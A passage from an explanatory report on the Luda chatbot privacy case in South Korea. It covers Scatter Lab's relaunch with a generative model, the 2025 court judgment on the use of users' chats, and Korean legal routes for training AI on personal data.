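But when Chea suggested that people might still feel the data was theirs even if its use was legal, Kim agreed that no amount of filtering would be enough if users could not accept it. In January the company had argued that separate, unidentifiable sentences posed no risk, but Kim now recognised that people might object to a stranger reading their words even with every name removed. He still treated this as a question of what users would accept, and did not say that they had never consented.

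### New data and generated replies

Kim's remedy was to have Luda say only "completely new sentences". He said it would learn the structure of a sentence from the database and change the content, so that "I'm still doing this" might become "I'm working hard". Likewise, the sentence about Minji at Hapjeong Station might become "I'm at a café near school with a friend".

The version Scatter Lab released on 27 October 2022 went further. According to Lee Seungjin, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, it used a model called Luda Gen 1 to generate each reply in real time from the context of the chat. A generative model writes a reply piece by piece, estimating at each step what is likely to come next, so it needs no store of finished sentences. This removed the most direct way for a private message to reach a stranger.

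Scatter Lab also said that the new design "fundamentally" blocked sentences written by humans. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because a model that imitates chat will write common human sentences such as "Just lying in bed" and may repeat rarer ones it has memorised. The company said it had pseudonymised the training database, which should make repeating a memorised sentence much less harmful, provided the process found the names this time.

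The company reported that 99.56% of replies in a random sample were safe, against a target of 99%. Lee Seungjin does not report whether a reply containing a real person's name would have counted as unsafe, so the figure is weak evidence about privacy.

The source of the new data is less clear. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reported in November 2023 that the company had discarded all previous training data and trained the new Luda on data without specific gender or age information, to reduce bias. The first response database had depended on that information. Kim's interview suggests that at least some of the new data came from Science of Love chats that users had agreed to share under the updated terms.

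"All over again" could mean that the company asked only about new uploads, or that it asked existing users about chats it already held. If it asked about old chats, it cannot have erased everything. In January it had planned to keep the original chats it had collected through the two apps. The conversations it later said it had erased may have been only the copies it made for Luda.

New terms could fix the vague wording the Commission had criticised, but they did not apply to the other person in each chat. Kim spoke only of consent from users. He said the company de-identified data "more strictly than the government's suggestion" and that outside experts regularly evaluated its work. The standard he meant is unclear, since the official criteria for masking conversations did not appear until February 2024. He also said that three people would check the data for discriminatory content. If that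 data included users' chats, the new safeguards involved people reading private messages, which users would probably want to know before consenting.

Kim has said less about the affair since then. At the relaunch he mentioned efforts to strengthen privacy protection and ethics checks, then said he hoped Luda would become a friend who helps people live happily. By November 2023 the company had two million users and was selling its technology to other businesses, with SK Telecom as its first partner. Kim named gaming, entertainment, commerce, education and mental health care as promising markets. Asia Economy described the 2020 trouble as "hate speech issues" and quoted nothing from Kim about consent.

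### The lawsuit and the missing database

On 21 January 2021, six days after Scatter Lab promised to destroy the response database, users asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to make the company preserve it as evidence, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021). The newspaper reported that around 400 people sued the next day. Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, put the number at about 300, with 286 applications by the evening of 21 January. The users' law firm, Taerim, said in both reports that it was closing the first round of applications and considering another, so the number was probably still changing.

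By August the company was saying it had erased the databases. The press reports do not show whether the court had ordered it to keep a copy first.

The response database mattered because Korean courts can require each plaintiff to prove that a company exposed her own information. In a suit over a hack of the accommodation app Yeogi Eottae, the court rejected the claims of 12 plaintiffs who could not prove this, according to Asia Economy's *Court Recognizes 'Yogiotte' Liability for Damages Over Customer Data Leak*. A Science of Love user could perhaps show from her account or a payment that she had uploaded a chat, but she would have needed the database to show that one of her sentences was available as a reply.

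The Commission's investigation may have made up for some of this. The judgment gives the same numbers of users and lines of chat as the Commission did, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, so the court probably relied on the Commission's findings. A claim about unauthorised training also needs less proof than a claim that Luda repeated a particular sentence.

### The judgment of June 2025

The court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025, more than four years after they sued. It found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain "clear, meaningful consent", in Hogan Lovells' words, and ordered the company to pay damages. The awards ranged from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won per person, according to Wooyoung Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025).

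Hogan Lovells' summary does not give the number of plaintiffs or explain why some received four times as much as others. In the Yeogi Eottae case, awards ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 won, depending on how badly the leak had affected each person. In Luda's case, a likely reason is the sensitivity of the messages, some of which were about people's sex lives.

Scatter Lab also relied on the research exemption in Article 28-2. It argued that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the model was scientific research. The defence required both arguments to succeed, and the court rejected both.

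The court agreed with the Commission on pseudonymisation. Its ruling on research seems to go further than the Commission's reported findings. Hogan Lovells does not give the court's reasons for this, which matter to other companies. If the court held that building a commercial chatbot is never scientific research, masking the data would not help a developer who lacks consent. If it held only that Scatter Lab's training did not qualify, perhaps because the company had left the data unmasked or had put the result straight into a public product, other developers could still use the research exemption.

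The awards are fairly ordinary for a Korean privacy case. After hackers stole the data of more than 10 million members of the online retailer Interpark, a court awarded 100,000 won each to members who had claimed 300,000, as Han reported in *Interpark Personal Information Leak Incident, Court Orders "Compensate 100,000 Won Each"*. Interpark and Yeogi Eottae had failed to keep intruders out, whereas Scatter Lab had chosen to use the messages itself. Headlines that call Luda's case a "data breach" obscure this difference, and the awards do not obviously reflect it.

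### Who gets the money

The 2021 sanction of 103.3 million won came to about 172 won for each of the 600,000 users, and none of it went to them. The smallest award in the lawsuit, 100,000 won, is about 580 times as much. The total Scatter Lab owes in the lawsuit may still be modest. If 400 people had won, it would owe between 40 million and 160 million won, a range that includes the amount of the 2021 sanction. Paying the smallest award to all 600,000 users would cost 60 billion won, or about $44 million.

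The company does not face that bill, because the suit was not a class action in the American sense, although Wooyoung Lee's *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action* (2025) and Hogan Lovells both use the term. In an American class action, a few people sue for everyone in the same position, and those who do nothing are usually included. The plaintiffs in the Luda case each had to apply through Hwanan Saramdeul ("Angry People"), a website for joint lawsuits. When they sued, South Korea allowed class actions for damages only in securities cases.

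The English label probably comes from *jipdan sosong*, literally "group lawsuit", which Korean newspapers use loosely. Kim Shin-young's *'2500명' 롯데카드 집단소송 2차 변론기일* (2026) uses both that term and *gongdong sosong*, or "joint suit", for a data-leak case brought by some 2,500 people against the credit card company Lotte Card. "Joint suit" is the more accurate term for Luda's case too. Users who did not join get nothing from this judgment, and people whose messages someone else uploaded were the least likely to know they might have a claim.

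Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025. Hogan Lovells still listed the case as under appeal at the end of April 2026, and no appeal ruling seems to have become public by early December. The appeal may therefore change the size of the awards or the ruling on the research defence.

### Training on user data under the 2026 rules

Korean law now offers developers several ways to train on personal data without asking for new consent. Hwang Hye-jin (2026) describes them in *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* ("Does AI training on personal data always need consent?"). Hwang is a lawyer at the firm DLG and advises companies that want to use such data.

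The Commission described one of these in its 2026 guide to writing privacy policies. Under Article 15(3) of the Privacy Act, a company may reuse data for a purpose reasonably related to the one for which it collected them. It must consider how closely the purposes are related, whether people could have foreseen the new use, whether that use unfairly harms their interests, and whether the company has protected the data, for instance by pseudonymising or encrypting them. If the reuse is continuous, the company must publish the criteria it applies. The guide's example is a company that trains its AI service on users' conversations with that service to improve its answers. Hwang suggests that such a company should tell users clearly about this use, let them opt out, and filter out details such as phone and account numbers.

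No court or regulator has applied this guidance to Luda, but on the facts the Commission found, Scatter Lab would probably fail on every factor. Using Science of Love chats to train a better relationship report would have been close to the guide's example. A chatbot that sent the same chats to strangers was a different product, and the Commission had already found that users would not have expected it. The company also had not masked the training corpus, and it offered to delete data on request only after the complaints began.

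Research on pseudonymised data remains a separate option. Hwang writes that scientific research includes developing and demonstrating technology, so AI development that uses scientific methods can qualify, even when it produces a new service unrelated to the data's original purpose. The company must separately store any information that could re-identify people, restrict access to it and keep records. Hwang's reading is hard to reconcile with the Luda judgment if the court meant to exclude commercial AI altogether, and the appeal may settle the point.

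Users may not be able to keep their data out of such research. Five mobile phone subscribers sued to stop their operator from pseudonymising their information and won in the Seoul High Court, but the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) overturned that ruling and sent the case back. Open Net, a digital rights group, condemned the decision, arguing that pseudonymisation partly destroys personal data and that people should have a say in it. If the decision applies generally, a Science of Love user who learned of the plan in advance might have had no right to stop Scatter Lab from masking her chats for research.

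Masking data, for example by blurring every face in a video, can also remove what a model needs to learn. An amendment to the Privacy Act, promulgated on 8 September 2026 and in force from 9 March 2027, will let companies use unmasked personal data for AI development in such cases. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025) had called for rules that protect personal data without hindering innovation.

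Hwang lists the conditions of the new exemption. The comparison with Luda below is an interpretation, because the exemption is untested and a presidential decree is to supply some of the details.

1. The company must have collected the data lawfully. Scatter Lab had not done so for children under 14 or for information about sex lives. The rest is doubtful, since the Commission also found that the two apps had failed to obtain clear consent.
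2. Developing or improving the AI must be difficult with anonymised or pseudonymised data. Scatter Lab would have struggled to argue this, having said in January 2021 that it had de-identified everything. It later built a second Luda on data that it described as pseudonymised.
3. The company must have safeguards that meet the standard in the decree. Whatever the decree requires, the unmasked training corpus would be unlikely to pass without strict controls on access.
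4. The purpose must include the public interest, the interests of the people concerned or of third parties, or a benefit to society. This is Luda's best chance. Kim told Chea that some users had written to say Luda was the only one to congratulate them on their birthday, and a company could present relief from loneliness as a social benefit. A commercial motive does not seem to rule this out.
5. The risk of unfair harm to the people concerned or to third parties must be markedly low. The response database would fail, because it sent private sentences to strangers. The model alone would have a better case. The reference to third parties could also help chat partners, whom the company's explanations in 2021 had left out.
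6. The Commission must approve the use. It can attach conditions and, where the risks are high enough under the decree, demand a risk assessment before it decides. Scatter Lab had no such procedure to follow in 2020, but it also did not ask its users clearly.

Even with approval, the exemption covers only developing an AI system or improving its performance. Scatter Lab might have been able to use it to train the model that chose Luda's replies, but probably not to send users' own sentences as replies.
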